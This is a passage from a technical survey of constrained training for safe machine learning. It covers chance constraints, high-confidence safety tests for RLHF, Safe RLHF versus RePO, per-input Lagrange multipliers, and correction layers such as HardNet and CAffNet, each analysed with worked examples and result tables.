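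The tenth smallest of 1,000 samples is a good estimate, but it may violate the constraint on as many as 1.7% of inputs. Choosing the fifth smallest instead gives more than 95% confidence that the share is at most 1%. This choice means accepting violations of four sampled constraints, which is possible only because the problem allows a positive failure probability. Boero and colleagues note that such methods are unavailable when the allowed probability is zero. Allowing failures also makes the optimal policy unsafe on 1% of inputs by design, with violations of up to 0.18.

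For controllers, a chance constraint usually covers the whole run. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, require that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a system stays in a safe set at every step. The average constraint described earlier limits the average share of unsafe steps to $\delta$ divided by the number of steps. It implies this requirement but is stricter, because it also counts how long each violation lasts.

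Chen and colleagues bound the reward lost by using the stricter average constraint. For steps numbered 0 to $T$ and a policy class that can represent any policy, the loss is at most

$$\hat\lambda^\star\,\delta\,\frac{T}{T+1},$$

where $\hat\lambda^\star$ is the multiplier of the stricter problem. With $\hat\lambda^\star=40$, $\delta=0.05$ and 100 steps, the loss is at most about 2 units of reward. A smaller $\delta$ does not always reduce this bound, because $\hat\lambda^\star$ may rise as the constraint tightens.

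### A safety test on held-out prompts

Another approach is to claim only something about the average, but to support it with data that played no part in training. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, do this for language models. Their method, HC-RLHF, works as follows:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a safety set.
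2. Train a model on the training set with a deliberately strict constraint, under which the mean cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must be at most the threshold.
3. Generate a response to each of the $m$ prompts in the safety set and score it with the cost model.
4. From the mean $\bar c$ and standard deviation $s$ of these scores, calculate an upper confidence bound on the average cost,

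$$U=\bar c+\frac{s}{\sqrt m}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1},$$

where $t_{1-\delta,m-1}$ is a quantile of Student's t-distribution.

5. Return the model if $U$ is at most the threshold, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

Suppose the threshold is zero, $\delta=0.1$, and the scores have mean −0.2 and standard deviation 5. With 4,000 prompts, $U$ is about −0.10 and the model passes. With 400 prompts, $U$ is about 0.12 and the method returns no model. The calculation doesn't depend on the richness of the network, because the weights were fixed before the test.

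The bound covers the average cost, not the cost at each input. If half of the prompts get responses of cost 4.8 and half get −5.2, the mean is −0.2 and the standard deviation is 5. The model passes with 4,000 prompts even though half its responses are unsafe. A developer could instead bound the overall share of unsafe responses by scoring each response 1 if it is unsafe and 0 otherwise. But the t-test is unsuitable for rare failures. If the sample contains none, the standard deviation and the bound are both zero, which would imply that failures never occur.

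The theorem states that the probability of HC-RLHF returning a model whose average cost is above the threshold is at most $\delta$. The theorem assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution, which is approximately true for large samples. If the costs are bounded, Hoeffding's inequality can be used without this assumption. As printed, the algorithm compares the bound with zero without subtracting the threshold from the costs, so the test is correct only when the threshold is zero.

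The probability $\delta$ applies to the whole procedure, so it doesn't bound the fraction of passing models that are unsafe. If training always produced a model slightly above the threshold, the test would still pass up to 10% of them at $\delta=0.1$, and every model that passed would be unsafe. If a developer tests ten such models, each on a new safety set, the chance that at least one passes can reach 65%, so an assessor should ask how many candidates the developer tested.

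To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran 30 trials on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 1,000 resampled prompts, a threshold of zero and $\delta=0.1$. None of the trials returned an unsafe model. If the trials were independent, 30 successes would put the failure rate below about 9.5% at 95% confidence, just under the promised 10%. Every candidate passed the test, so the trials never showed the test rejecting an unsafe model.

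In a second experiment, the researchers compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on a model with 3 billion parameters, at thresholds of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. The researchers ran each setting only once, which they acknowledge is too little to estimate a failure rate. The difference may also come from HC-RLHF's stricter training constraint rather than its safety test, since a model can meet a threshold without taking the test.

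### When deployment inputs come from another distribution

All these guarantees assume that deployment inputs follow the same distribution as the sample. Chittepu and colleagues warn that this assumption can fail for language models, because harmful prompts that were rare in training may become common, and users may rephrase requests to avoid detection.

A claim about the average can fail after a very small change in the mix of prompts. In the example with costs of 4.8 and −5.2, each type makes up half of the prompts and the average is −0.2. If the share of the first type rises from 50% to 53%, the average becomes 0.1 and the constraint fails, even though the model responds to every prompt as before.

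A claim about the share of inputs that cause violations weakens as those inputs become more common. If no input becomes more than $w$ times as likely, a violation share of $\varepsilon$ can grow to at most $w\varepsilon$, so a share of 0.3% can reach 3% when $w=10$. There is no useful limit when users choose their inputs deliberately, because they can send only the prompts on which the policy fails.

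A policy that was safe on almost every input would remain so under any change that only altered how often existing inputs occur. Training on a finite sample does not guarantee such a policy, but per-input constraints can make performance less dependent on the mix of inputs. Boero and colleagues tested this with a network that predicts whether a team of AI agents will solve a coding problem. Most of the training problems came from the MBPP benchmark and far fewer from HumanEval. Compared with ordinary training, per-input constraints with clipped multipliers raised test accuracy by 10.0% on HumanEval and lowered it by 0.7% on MBPP. Because the training data included some HumanEval problems, the experiment did not test problems from an entirely new source.

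## Training with a constraint on each input

Training methods for safe policies differ in how they weight violations. They can put one weight on the average cost, one weight on violations alone, or a separate weight on each input.

### One multiplier for the average cost

*Safe RLHF* is the usual baseline for language models. It imposes an average constraint and trains with a single multiplier $\lambda$:

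1. The model answers a batch of prompts, and the reward model and cost model score the answers.
2. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps, adjusts the weights to raise the average of $R-\lambda C$, where $R$ is the reward and $C$ the cost.
3. The multiplier rises if the average cost is above zero and falls if it is below, but never becomes negative.

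Once the average cost is below zero, the multiplier shrinks and training puts more weight on helpfulness, even if many answers are still unsafe. While the multiplier is positive, lowering the cost of a safe answer from −10 to −20 counts as much as lowering the cost of an unsafe one from 5 to −5, even though only the second change makes an answer safe.

Peng and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on prompts for which its average cost was already below the threshold. At the end of training, about a third of the 128 answers in each batch were still unsafe with Safe RLHF, compared with only a few with their own method.

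### Penalising only the violations

Their method, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), dates from 2024 and replaces the cost with $\max(C,0)$, so safe answers cannot offset unsafe ones. The equivalence theorem states that maximising reward under a constraint on every prompt-response pair is the same problem as

$$\min_\pi\max_{\lambda\ge0}\ -\mathbb{E}[R]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\max(C,0)].$$

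If a policy has a positive probability of violating the constraint, the inner maximum is infinite, so the minimisation excludes that policy. Otherwise, the last term is zero and only the original objective remains.

The theorem is vacuous for a softmax network under plain sampling. Such a network gives every unsafe response a nonzero probability, so the inner maximum is infinite whether the weights are good or bad. In practice, the method has to use a finite penalty.

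The algorithm sorts each batch into safe and unsafe answers. For safe answers, it raises only the reward. For unsafe answers, it raises

$$\frac{L_r-\lambda L_c}{1+\lambda},$$

where $L_r$ and $L_c$ are PPO's objectives for reward and cost. Sorting is necessary because PPO compares each answer with what the model usually achieves, so a negative $L_c$ does not show that an answer is safe. After each batch, $\lambda$ grows in proportion to the average of $\max(C,0)$. It never falls, and the algorithm caps it, at 15 for Alpaca-7B and at 80 for Llama3.2-3B, a smaller open model.

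The division by $1+\lambda$ limits the penalty more than the cap does. The theorem needs a penalty that can grow without limit, but the implemented weight on $L_c$ is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which never exceeds 1. It is 0.5 at $\lambda=1$, 0.94 at $\lambda=15$ and 0.99 at $\lambda=80$. Raising $\lambda$ further mainly reduces how much the reward of unsafe answers counts.

The measured results are nevertheless better than those of Safe RLHF:

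| Model | Safety training | Average cost | Rated safe by the cost model | Rated safe by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | none | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

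Safe RLHF met its constraint on average cost for both models, with averages far below zero, yet more than 9% of its answers on Alpaca-7B were unsafe. RePO's target was a violation rate of zero, but the measured rate was about 4% on Alpaca-7B and 9% on Llama3.2-3B, according to the same cost model used to train it.

Most of the gap between 96% and 72% comes from the difference in prompts. The cost model rated answers to test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset used for training. GPT-4o rated answers to 100 of those prompts and to several hundred from four other collections. On the 100 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, GPT-4o rated 94% of the RePO answers from Alpaca-7B as safe, close to the cost model's 96%. On 100 prompts containing dangerous misconceptions about physical safety, such as cleaning one's teeth by holding soda in the mouth for an hour, it rated only 49% as safe.

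The same breakdown accounts for the gap between the two judges before safety training, when GPT-4 rated 48% of Alpaca-7B's answers to PKU-SafeRLHF prompts as safe and the cost model rated 44% as safe. The gap is larger for the Safe RLHF model, with GPT-4 rating 81% of its answers as safe and the cost model 91%. The standard error for a sample of 100 prompts is about 4 percentage points, so chance may explain some of that difference, but the model may also have learned to give answers that the cost model in particular rates as safe.

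The RePO and Safe RLHF models that Peng and colleagues compare differ in more than the rectified cost, although the researchers treat the comparison as a test of that alone. The Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B was a released model that other researchers had trained. Peng and colleagues trained both versions of Llama3.2-3B themselves, but used a learning rate two and a half times higher for RePO.

### A multiplier for each training example

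RePO still applies one penalty to all prompts, and a violation on a rare prompt hardly changes that penalty. Hounie and colleagues (July 2026) therefore store a separate multiplier for each training example.

In the safety task, the model should stay close to a helpful starting model on ordinary instructions, as measured by the KL divergence. The probability of a given refusal text must be above a set level on each harmful prompt, and the probability of a refusal must be below another level on each harmless prompt. For numerical stability, the constraints apply to the log probability divided by the number of tokens.

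Write $v_i$ for the violation on example $i$, which is negative when the constraint holds with a margin. Training minimises an augmented Lagrangian,

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[\ell_0(x_i)+\alpha\Big(v_i+\frac{\lambda_i}{2\alpha}\Big)_+^2-\frac{\lambda_i^2}{4\alpha}\Big],$$

where $\ell_0$ is the loss to minimise and $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values with zero. When the bracket is positive, the constraint terms simplify to $\lambda_iv_i+\alpha v_i^2$, which is the ordinary Lagrangian term plus a quadratic penalty. The weight on the example's violation is then $\lambda_i+2\alpha v_i$. After each batch, the multipliers of the examples in it move up or down by the violation times a step size, and a multiplier whose constraint holds with a large margin decays towards zero.

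The quadratic term can close a duality gap that would otherwise require mixing. For the car with only a cautious and a fast policy, an ordinary multiplier left a gap of 5. With $\lambda=0$ and a quadratic penalty, the cautious policy scores 0 and the fast one, with reward 10 and cost 1, scores $10-\alpha$. When $\alpha\ge10$, the best score is 0, which matches the constrained optimum and closes the gap. When $\alpha>10$, only the cautious policy achieves that score.

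In the safety experiment, $\alpha$ was 1,000, the multiplier step size was 1 and training passed over the data ten times. If an example has a constant violation of 0.1, the squared penalty adds $2\times1{,}000\times0.1=200$ to its weight, while ten multiplier updates add only 1. Unless an example began with a far larger violation, most of its added weight must have come from the squared penalty rather than its multiplier. The comparison with average constraints is still informative, because the squared penalty also applies to each example separately.

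#### What the constraint promises

Hounie and colleagues prove that the duality gap is zero on the training sample for a relaxed version of the problem, in which the optimiser can violate constraints in exchange for a penalty. The proof requires the objective to be bounded below, the set of weights to be compact, and the losses to be bounded and continuous in the weights. It does not require Slater's condition, because any policy satisfies the constraints once they are relaxed enough. It assumes exact minimisation for each set of multipliers, whereas the experiments used one gradient step per update.

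Even a model that satisfied every constraint exactly would not have a certified failure rate, because the constraint covers only one refusal text for each prompt. At a threshold of −0.24 per token, one of the values the researchers tried, a ten-token refusal needs a probability of only $e^{-2.4}$, or about 9%. The remaining 91% could go to other refusals or to dangerous instructions, and the model would satisfy the constraint either way.

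#### What the experiment measured

The starting model was Llama-7B, fine-tuned on 1,000 long instruction-answer pairs. The harmful prompts came from BeaverTails, a dataset with human safety labels. On the worst 5% of test inputs, the mean loss per token was 0.32 with a fixed penalty, 0.31 with average constraints and 0.09 with per-input constraints. If the thresholds were the same, the difference of 0.22 between the two kinds of constraint means that a ten-token refusal is about nine times less probable under average constraints ($e^{2.2}\approx9$).

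The experiment also included *SafeDPO* (2025), which adapts direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Hounie and colleagues cite it as evidence that small changes to that method's loss can match or beat reinforcement learning on safety. In the table, "refusals" is the share of 600 held-out BeaverTails prompts that the model refused, and "harmless" is the share of answers to PKU-SafeRLHF prompts that a cost model rated below zero. The win rate measures helpfulness against the starting model, as judged by GPT-5.1 and corrected for length.

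| Training | Refusals | Harmless | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0% | 29.9% | 50.0% |
| SafeDPO, Δ = 5 | 48.2% | 32.6% | 32.3% |
| SafeDPO, Δ = 10 | 74.7% | 78.6% | 15.7% |
| average constraint, −0.32 | 39.7% | 56.8% | 49.6% |
| average constraint, −0.28 | 70.0% | 88.0% | 44.2% |
| average constraint, −0.24 | 100.0% | 96.4% | 41.2% |
| per-input constraint | 99.8% | 96.6% | 45.0% |
| per-input, relaxed, β = 20 | 73.0% | 76.6% | 46.8% |
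| per-input, relaxed, β = 5 | 21.0% | 45.8% | 49.9% |

In the runs in the table, the strictest average constraint was as safe as the per-input constraint on both measures, but it reduced helpfulness by 9 percentage points rather than 5. The per-input constraint has a larger advantage in a second set of figures in the paper, where 96% of answers were harmless with the per-input constraint, with a spread of 2 points, and 78% with the same average constraint, with a spread of 30 points. The table apparently shows one of the better runs for the average constraint, so that constraint can reach the same safety, but less reliably.

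SafeDPO did badly here. At Δ = 10, a setting that made it refuse more, it lost more than two thirds of its comparisons with the starting model and still answered a quarter of the harmful prompts. The test favoured the constrained models, though, because they had trained on standard refusals and a response counted as a refusal if it began with one of a few set phrases, such as "I'm sorry". The cost model's rating does not depend on such phrases, but SafeDPO's results on it varied widely, with a mean of 47% and a spread of 30 points at Δ = 10. SafeDPO can therefore fail on this data, but a fair test of its claim would also need the paired data it was designed for.

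The relaxed versions lost much of their safety, and the formula shows why. Allowing a violation $u$ at a price of $\beta u^2$ has the effect of lowering the quadratic weight from $\alpha$ to

$$\frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

With $\alpha=1{,}000$ and $\beta=20$, this is 19.6, a reduction of 98%. With $\beta=5$, it is 5.0. The relaxation is called "learned" because it adapts to each example, but with these settings the model could violate almost any constraint for a small penalty. Among the least safe models, the method had no clear advantage. The model trained with the loosest average constraint refused nearly twice as many harmful prompts as the one trained with $\beta=5$, at almost the same helpfulness.

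### Why a stricter average left the worst cases alone

Hounie and colleagues tested whether demanding a lower average would fix the inputs that average constraints can leave unsafe. They used a different task, in which a model ranks ten passages by relevance to a query and should prefer short ones. The constraint requires the relevant passage to outscore each irrelevant passage by a margin.

| Constraint | Average slack | Mean of the worst 5% |
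|---|---|---|
| average, 50 | −59 | 112 |
| average, 75 | −91 | 138 |
| average, 100 | −155 | 144 |
| per-input, 3 | −3.8 | 1.5 |

A negative slack means the constraint is satisfied with a margin. As the researchers tightened the average constraint, the average improved by 96 points, but the worst cases got slightly worse.

The average can improve in this way because every query has the same weight. Suppose 95% of queries are easy and 5% hard. Increasing the margin by 101 points on the easy queries lowers the average by about 96, even if nothing changes on the hard ones. If the margin is easier to increase on easy queries, the optimiser will increase it there. A tighter limit on the average would help only if violations on different inputs rose and fell together.

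A per-input constraint gives no further reward for improving easy queries once they reach the margin, so the rest of training focuses on the hard ones. It also did better on the objective, with an average loss for passage length of 1.3, compared with 40 under the strictest average constraint.

Hounie and colleagues draw the same conclusion about larger fixed penalties, but their figures support it less well. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 reduced the mean of the worst 5% from 112 to 21, but it also nearly doubled the loss for passage length, from 44 to 81. A large uniform penalty can therefore shorten the tail, but it also penalises queries that do not need it.

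The ranking result does not necessarily carry over to safety. Passage scores have no upper limit, so easy queries can keep gaining margin. The log-probability of a refusal cannot rise above zero, which limits how much easy prompts can compensate for hard ones. As the threshold approaches zero, almost every prompt must meet it for the average to do so. That may be why the strictest average constraint reached a refusal rate of 100% in the safety task.

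### Networks that output the multiplier

A controller may visit infinitely many states, so it cannot store a multiplier for each one. Ma and colleagues train a second neural network, the multiplier network, which takes a state and outputs its multiplier. Their algorithm, Feasible Actor-Critic, alternates between improving the policy under the current multipliers and raising or lowering the multipliers according to each state's expected total cost.

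The multipliers can also show where safety is impossible. If a state satisfies the constraint with a margin, its multiplier should be zero. If the constraint is just met and limits the reward, the multiplier should be finite and positive. If no policy is safe from that state, the violation never disappears and the multiplier keeps growing. In the emergency-braking example, this happens for a car at 20 m/s with an obstacle 30 metres ahead. Since training has to stop, Ma and colleagues choose a cut-off above which they treat a multiplier as infinite. They derive these rules by assuming strong duality (a duality gap of zero), which they concede may not hold in complex environments.

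Ma and colleagues compare per-state and average constraints in two theorems. They state in one that if every starting state has a safe policy, any policy that meets the per-state constraints also meets the average constraint. They state in the other that, under convexity assumptions, the best policy under per-state constraints earns at least as much reward as the best policy under the average constraint. But a stricter constraint cannot raise the best reward, because it leaves fewer policies to choose from, so the two rewards must be equal where both theorems apply. In their experiments, Ma and colleagues report that their method earned higher rewards with fewer violations than earlier methods. The extra reward must come from better optimisation, or from tasks where some starting states are unavoidably unsafe and an average constraint requires the policy to compensate by being safer from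 other states.

#### Why the multipliers oscillate

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Feasible Actor-Critic trained unsteadily and that its designers acknowledged this limitation. Even a single multiplier can oscillate around its solution, because it lags behind the policy and overshoots in both directions.

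A network makes this worse because a change at one state spreads to others. Suppose two equally common states have multipliers $w$ and $0.8w$, which depend on the same weight $w$. The first exceeds its cost limit by 1 and the second is below its limit by 0.5. With a step size of 1, gradient ascent changes $w$ by

$$\tfrac12(1\times1)+\tfrac12(-0.5\times0.8)=0.3.$$

The multiplier of the safe state rises by 0.24, whereas it would have fallen by 0.25 if the multipliers were independent. The policy now avoids a safe state because that state resembles a dangerous one. Zhang and colleagues describe a second problem. When the policy improves and stops visiting a dangerous region, the network trains on other states and forgets the high multipliers it had learned for that region, so the policy can return there.

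#### The augmented version

Their remedy, called ALaM, has two parts. A quadratic penalty responds to a violation at once, without waiting for the multiplier to catch up. The multiplier network also no longer follows the gradient directly. Instead, the algorithm calculates a target for each state,

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(x)=\max\{\lambda(x)+\rho F(x),\,0\},$$

and trains the network to predict it. Here $\rho$ is the weight of the quadratic penalty and $F(x)$ is at most zero exactly when the policy stays safe at all times from state $x$. If both states in the example have a multiplier of 1, $\rho=1$, and the values of $F$ are 1 and −0.5, the targets are 2 and 0.5. A sufficiently flexible network can fit both, so the safe state's multiplier falls as it should.

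The choice of $F$ affects how well this works. Zhang and colleagues mention one option, the discounted number of future violations, which is never negative. The target then never falls below the current multiplier, so a multiplier that grows too large stays too large. Slater's condition also fails, because no policy can satisfy the constraint with a margin. A function that measures the distance from danger avoids both problems because it can be negative.

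Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge under standard assumptions, and that if training converges, the resulting policy is feasible and optimal. In their experiments, ALaM combined with soft actor-critic, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, earned higher rewards, was safer, and trained more steadily than existing methods. They also found that an earlier augmented method, designed for a single multiplier, did little to reduce the oscillation of a multiplier network and often lowered task performance.

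### Is enforcement on each sample brittle?

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that enforcing safety on each sample is brittle. The 2026 results are relevant to three ways this could be true.

Training with a constraint on each input could be unstable, and early multiplier networks did oscillate, but the augmented methods seem to solve this problem. In the ranking task of Hounie and colleagues, ranking quality stayed between 0.737 and 0.743 on a scale from 0 to 1 when $\alpha$ changed from 1 to 1,000. Quality also stayed above 0.72 when they changed the multiplier step size a hundredfold, whereas with an ordinary Lagrangian a smaller step size lowered it from 0.71 to 0.49. In a task about deciding when to call software tools, a one-billion-parameter model trained with per-input constraints scored 77.2 with a spread of 0.3 on recognising when it needed a follow-up question, compared with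 60.2 and a spread of 12.1 under average constraints. On another model of the same size, both methods were stable, so average constraints are not always less reliable.

Wrong labels could also be a problem, because a constraint that must hold on every example forces the model to refuse a harmless prompt that an annotator has marked as dangerous. An average constraint can still be met if the model answers a few such prompts. The safety experiment hardly tested this, because Hounie and colleagues kept only examples that more than two annotators had labeled unanimously, and only from the three most common categories of harm. They intend relaxation to protect against bad labels, but it sharply reduced refusals of harmful prompts in the same experiment.

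The objection is strongest for unseen inputs. Before choosing BeaverTails, Hounie and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on PKU-SafeRLHF with per-input constraints. The constraints clearly changed the probabilities of unsafe responses on the training examples but barely changed them on the test examples. In a separate experiment on ranking pairs of answers, a model trained with per-input constraints ranked 5% more of the training pairs correctly than one trained with a standard preference method, but the same number of test pairs.

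## Building the constraint into the output

For some constraints, a developer can make a network safe on unseen inputs too, by adding a fixed final layer that corrects every unsafe output. The correction works at every input and for any weights, so safety no longer depends on the training data or the optimiser. To build this layer, the developer needs a formula that specifies which outputs are safe at each input.

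### Correcting one affine constraint

Suppose the output $y$ is a list of numbers, such as motor commands, and the constraint is

$$a(x)\cdot y\le b(x).$$

This constraint is affine in $y$, so its boundary is a line or a flat surface. The vector $a(x)$ and the number $b(x)$ can be any functions of the input that the software can compute.

Let $f$ be the network's raw output. If $a\cdot f\le b$, the layer leaves it alone. Otherwise the layer looks for the closest safe output. Moving the output by a vector $s$ changes $a\cdot y$ by at most $\|a\|\|s\|$, so removing a violation of $a\cdot f-b$ takes a move of length at least $(a\cdot f-b)/\|a\|$. A move of exactly this length works if it points straight against $a$. The corrected output is therefore

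$$P(f)=f-\frac{a}{\|a\|^2}\max(a\cdot f-b,\,0).$$

*HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) works through a case in which the first of two outputs must be at least $x$ times the second. The outputs could be a car's planned following distance in metres and its planned speed in metres per second, with a required time gap of $x$ seconds. Then $a=(-1,x)$ and $b=0$. Suppose $x=1$ and the raw output is $(3,5)$. The violation is $-3+5=2$ and $\|a\|^2=2$, so the layer subtracts $(-1,1)$ and returns $(4,4)$. If the input changes to $x=2$, the same raw output has a violation of 7 and $\|a\|^2=5$, so the layer returns $(4.4,\,2.2)$. Both corrected outputs meet their constraint exactly.

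The formula has a derivative almost everywhere, so the developer can train the network with the layer in place. The optimiser then improves the corrected outputs, which are the ones the system will use.

### Several constraints at once

With several constraints, the closest safe output generally has no simple formula. HardNet uses a different correction that does have one. Let each row of a matrix $A(x)$ hold the coefficients of one constraint, and let $b^l(x)$ and $b^u(x)$ hold the lower and upper limits. The corrected output is

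$$P(f)=f+A^+\big[(b^l-Af)_+-(Af-b^u)_+\big],\qquad A^+=A^\top(AA^\top)^{-1},$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values with zero. Since $AA^+$ is the identity matrix, multiplying both sides by $A$ shows that the correction moves each row's value to the nearest point between its limits. A row that already meets its limits keeps its value.

This correction can move the output farther than necessary. Suppose the constraints are $y_1\le1$ and $y_1+y_2\le3$, and the raw output is $(2,1)$. The closest safe output is $(1,1)$, but HardNet returns $(1,2)$ because it keeps $y_1+y_2$ at 3.

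The formula works only if at least one output meets all the constraints and $A(x)$ has full row rank, which means that no row is a linear combination of the others. $A(x)$ can therefore have at most as many rows as the output has numbers. A steering and braking command has two numbers, so HardNet can impose lower and upper limits on at most two linear combinations of them.

### Does the correction limit what the network can represent?

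A layer that always returned the same safe output would also satisfy the constraint, but it would be useless. Min and Azizan prove that HardNet keeps the network's expressive power. If the uncorrected networks can approximate every function in some class, the corrected networks can approximate every function in that class that meets the constraints.

Let $f^\star$ be a safe target. Because $f^\star$ meets the constraints, the raw output $f$ can violate them by at most $\|A\|\|f-f^\star\|$. The correction multiplies this violation by $A^+$, once for the lower limits and once for the upper ones, so

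$$\|P(f)-f^\star\|\le\big(1+2\|A^+\|\|A\|\big)\|f-f^\star\|.$$

If $A(x)$ is continuous on a compact set of inputs, the factor in brackets is at most some constant $K$. To approximate the target to within $\eta$, it is enough to start from an ordinary network within $\eta/K$ of it, up to a fixed factor that depends on how we measure the error.

Unlike an ordinary approximation, the corrected network needs no safety margin. In the emergency-braking example, it can brake at exactly the maximum even when the car is only 40 metres from the obstacle.

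However, the constant $K$ can be large when two constraints are nearly parallel. For example, $K$ is about 400 for the constraints $y_1\le0$ and $y_1+0.01y_2\le1$. If the target is $(0,0)$ and the raw output is $(0.01,0)$, HardNet returns $(0,1)$. This output is still safe, but the error has grown from 0.01 to 1, which may reduce task performance.

### Any number of constraints

Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CAffNet*, remove the limit on the number of constraints. Their layer leaves a safe raw output unchanged and otherwise works as follows:

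1. Choose a group of constraints, with at most as many constraints as there are output numbers.
2. Compute a candidate output that meets every constraint in the group with equality. If many outputs do so, a second trained network influences which one becomes the candidate.
3. Repeat for every possible group.
4. Discard the candidates that violate any of the original constraints, and return the remaining one closest to the raw output.

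If a safe output exists, at least one candidate meets all the constraints. The safe outputs form a region with flat sides, and a small group of constraints is enough to define one of its smallest faces, such as a corner. The candidate for that group lies on that face, so it is safe.

Zhao and colleagues also state that CAffNet can approximate every function that meets the constraints. Their proof has a gap, because it compares the final output with a candidate without checking that the candidate is safe. The gap is easy to close. If the second network outputs zero and we use Euclidean distance, one of the candidates is the closest safe output to $f$. Moving to the closest point of a convex region never increases the distance to any point in the region, including the target, so the final output approximates the target at least as well as $f$ does.

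The number of groups grows quickly with the number of constraints and outputs. Thirteen constraints on two outputs give 91 groups, but 100 constraints on ten outputs give about 19 trillion. A reduced version that uses only single constraints and groups of the largest size still has about 17 trillion groups in the second case.

### Constraints on future states

For a vehicle, an output is unsafe because of where it leads, so the developer has to translate a rule about future states into a rule about the current command. A common tool for this is a control barrier function $h(x)$, which is zero or more only at safe states. If every command satisfies

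$$\dot h\ge-\alpha h$$

for some $\alpha>0$, then $h$ shrinks at most exponentially and never becomes negative. For many physical systems the rate of change $\dot h$ is affine in the command, so this is an affine constraint that a correction layer can enforce.

In the emergency-braking example, let $D$ be the distance to the obstacle, $v$ the speed and $u$ the acceleration. With a maximum deceleration of 5 m/s², the car would have $h=D-v^2/10$ metres to spare after an emergency stop. Then $\dot h=-v-vu/5$, and the condition becomes

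$$u\le\frac{5\alpha h}{v}-5.$$

At 20 m/s and 50 metres, with $\alpha=0.5$ per second, the car must brake at 3.75 m/s² or more. At 40 metres it must brake at 5 m/s² or more. At 30 metres the required braking is 6.25 m/s², which the brakes cannot deliver, so no available command is safe and the guarantee no longer applies. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) states the same condition for guardrails on AI agents. A guardrail is guaranteed to have a safe action only if the agent starts in a state from which some policy stays safe.

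The guarantee also depends on the model of the car. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 40 metres from the obstacle, on a wet road that limits its deceleration to 3 m/s². The layer would command full braking and its output would satisfy the constraint throughout, but the car would still hit the obstacle at 12.6 m/s. The proof also requires the condition to hold at every instant, while a digital controller updates its command only at intervals.

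Zhao and colleagues warn that their guarantee covers only the constraints the developer specified and does not show that these constraints are complete or that the system model is accurate.

### Violations, performance and run time

Min and Azizan tested HardNet on a simulated robot that had to avoid two elliptical obstacles while keeping low a combined measure of distance from the goal and control effort. Their comparison included a standard controller that solves an optimisation problem at every state to find the safe command closest to a nominal one.

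| Controller | Task cost | Largest violation | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| optimisation at every state | 948 | 0 | 579 ms |
| plain network | 422 | 158 | 0.23 ms |
| network trained with a penalty | 480 | 6.9 | 0.22 ms |
| HardNet | 519 | 0 | 2.7 ms |

HardNet's cost was 8% higher than the penalised network's and 45% lower than the optimisation-based controller's. That controller stays close to its nominal commands and cannot plan for the whole journey. HardNet was also about 200 times faster than the controller.

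In another experiment, the researchers trained the networks on 50 points of a curve between −1.2 and 1.2, then tested them on the wider range from −2 to 2. The largest violation was 3.2 for the plain network and 3.7 for the penalised one, so the penalty gave no protection on unfamiliar inputs. HardNet had no violations, and its mean squared error was 0.16, compared with 1.85 for the plain network. The constraints gave HardNet information about the curve where there were no training points.

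HardNet did violate constraints in tests by Zhao and colleagues, who deliberately used more constraints than outputs, which breaks HardNet's assumptions. One task was to learn to solve optimisation problems with five variables, three equalities and five inequalities. HardNet missed nearly all the equalities by a small amount, while CAffNet met them all. CAffNet took 1.3 seconds on the test set, compared with 26 seconds for a conventional solver and 0.002 seconds for HardNet. The reduced version took 0.7 seconds, which fits the drop in groups from 1,023 to 473.

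Safety raised the task cost more in their robot experiment, which had three obstacles and limits on position and speed. CAffNet had no violations, but its average task cost was 862,000, compared with 438,000 for a penalised network and 451,000 for HardNet, both of which collided with obstacles. Part of this difference may come from how the researchers described the obstacles. A robot is outside an obstacle if it is beyond at least one of the obstacle's edges, which is not an affine condition. They replaced this condition with a smooth approximation that, for an obstacle with five edges, can keep the robot an extra 16 centimetres away.

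A safe robot may also fail to reach its goal. When Zhao and colleagues trained a plain network and added the correction only after training, the robot got stuck near an obstacle. Zou and colleagues' topological theorems explain one way this can happen. When the starts surround an obstacle, no continuous policy can bring the robot safely to the goal from every start, and HardNet's policy is continuous if the raw output, $A$ and the limits all vary continuously with the state. CAffNet can jump between candidates, so the theorems do not rule out that it could do this.

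### Other ways to build in a constraint

ConstraintNet, another architecture, describes the safe region by its corners. A softmax gives each corner a weight, and the output is the weighted average of the corners. If the region is convex, every such average lies inside it, so the constraint holds whatever the network's parameters are. For example, if the safe steering angles run from −0.2 to 0.1 radians and the softmax gives weights of 0.25 and 0.75, the output is 0.025. But the developer has to supply the corners for each input, and even a simple box of limits on ten outputs has 1,024 corners. In exact arithmetic the softmax never gives a corner a weight of one, so the output can approach a corner, such as full braking, but never reach it.

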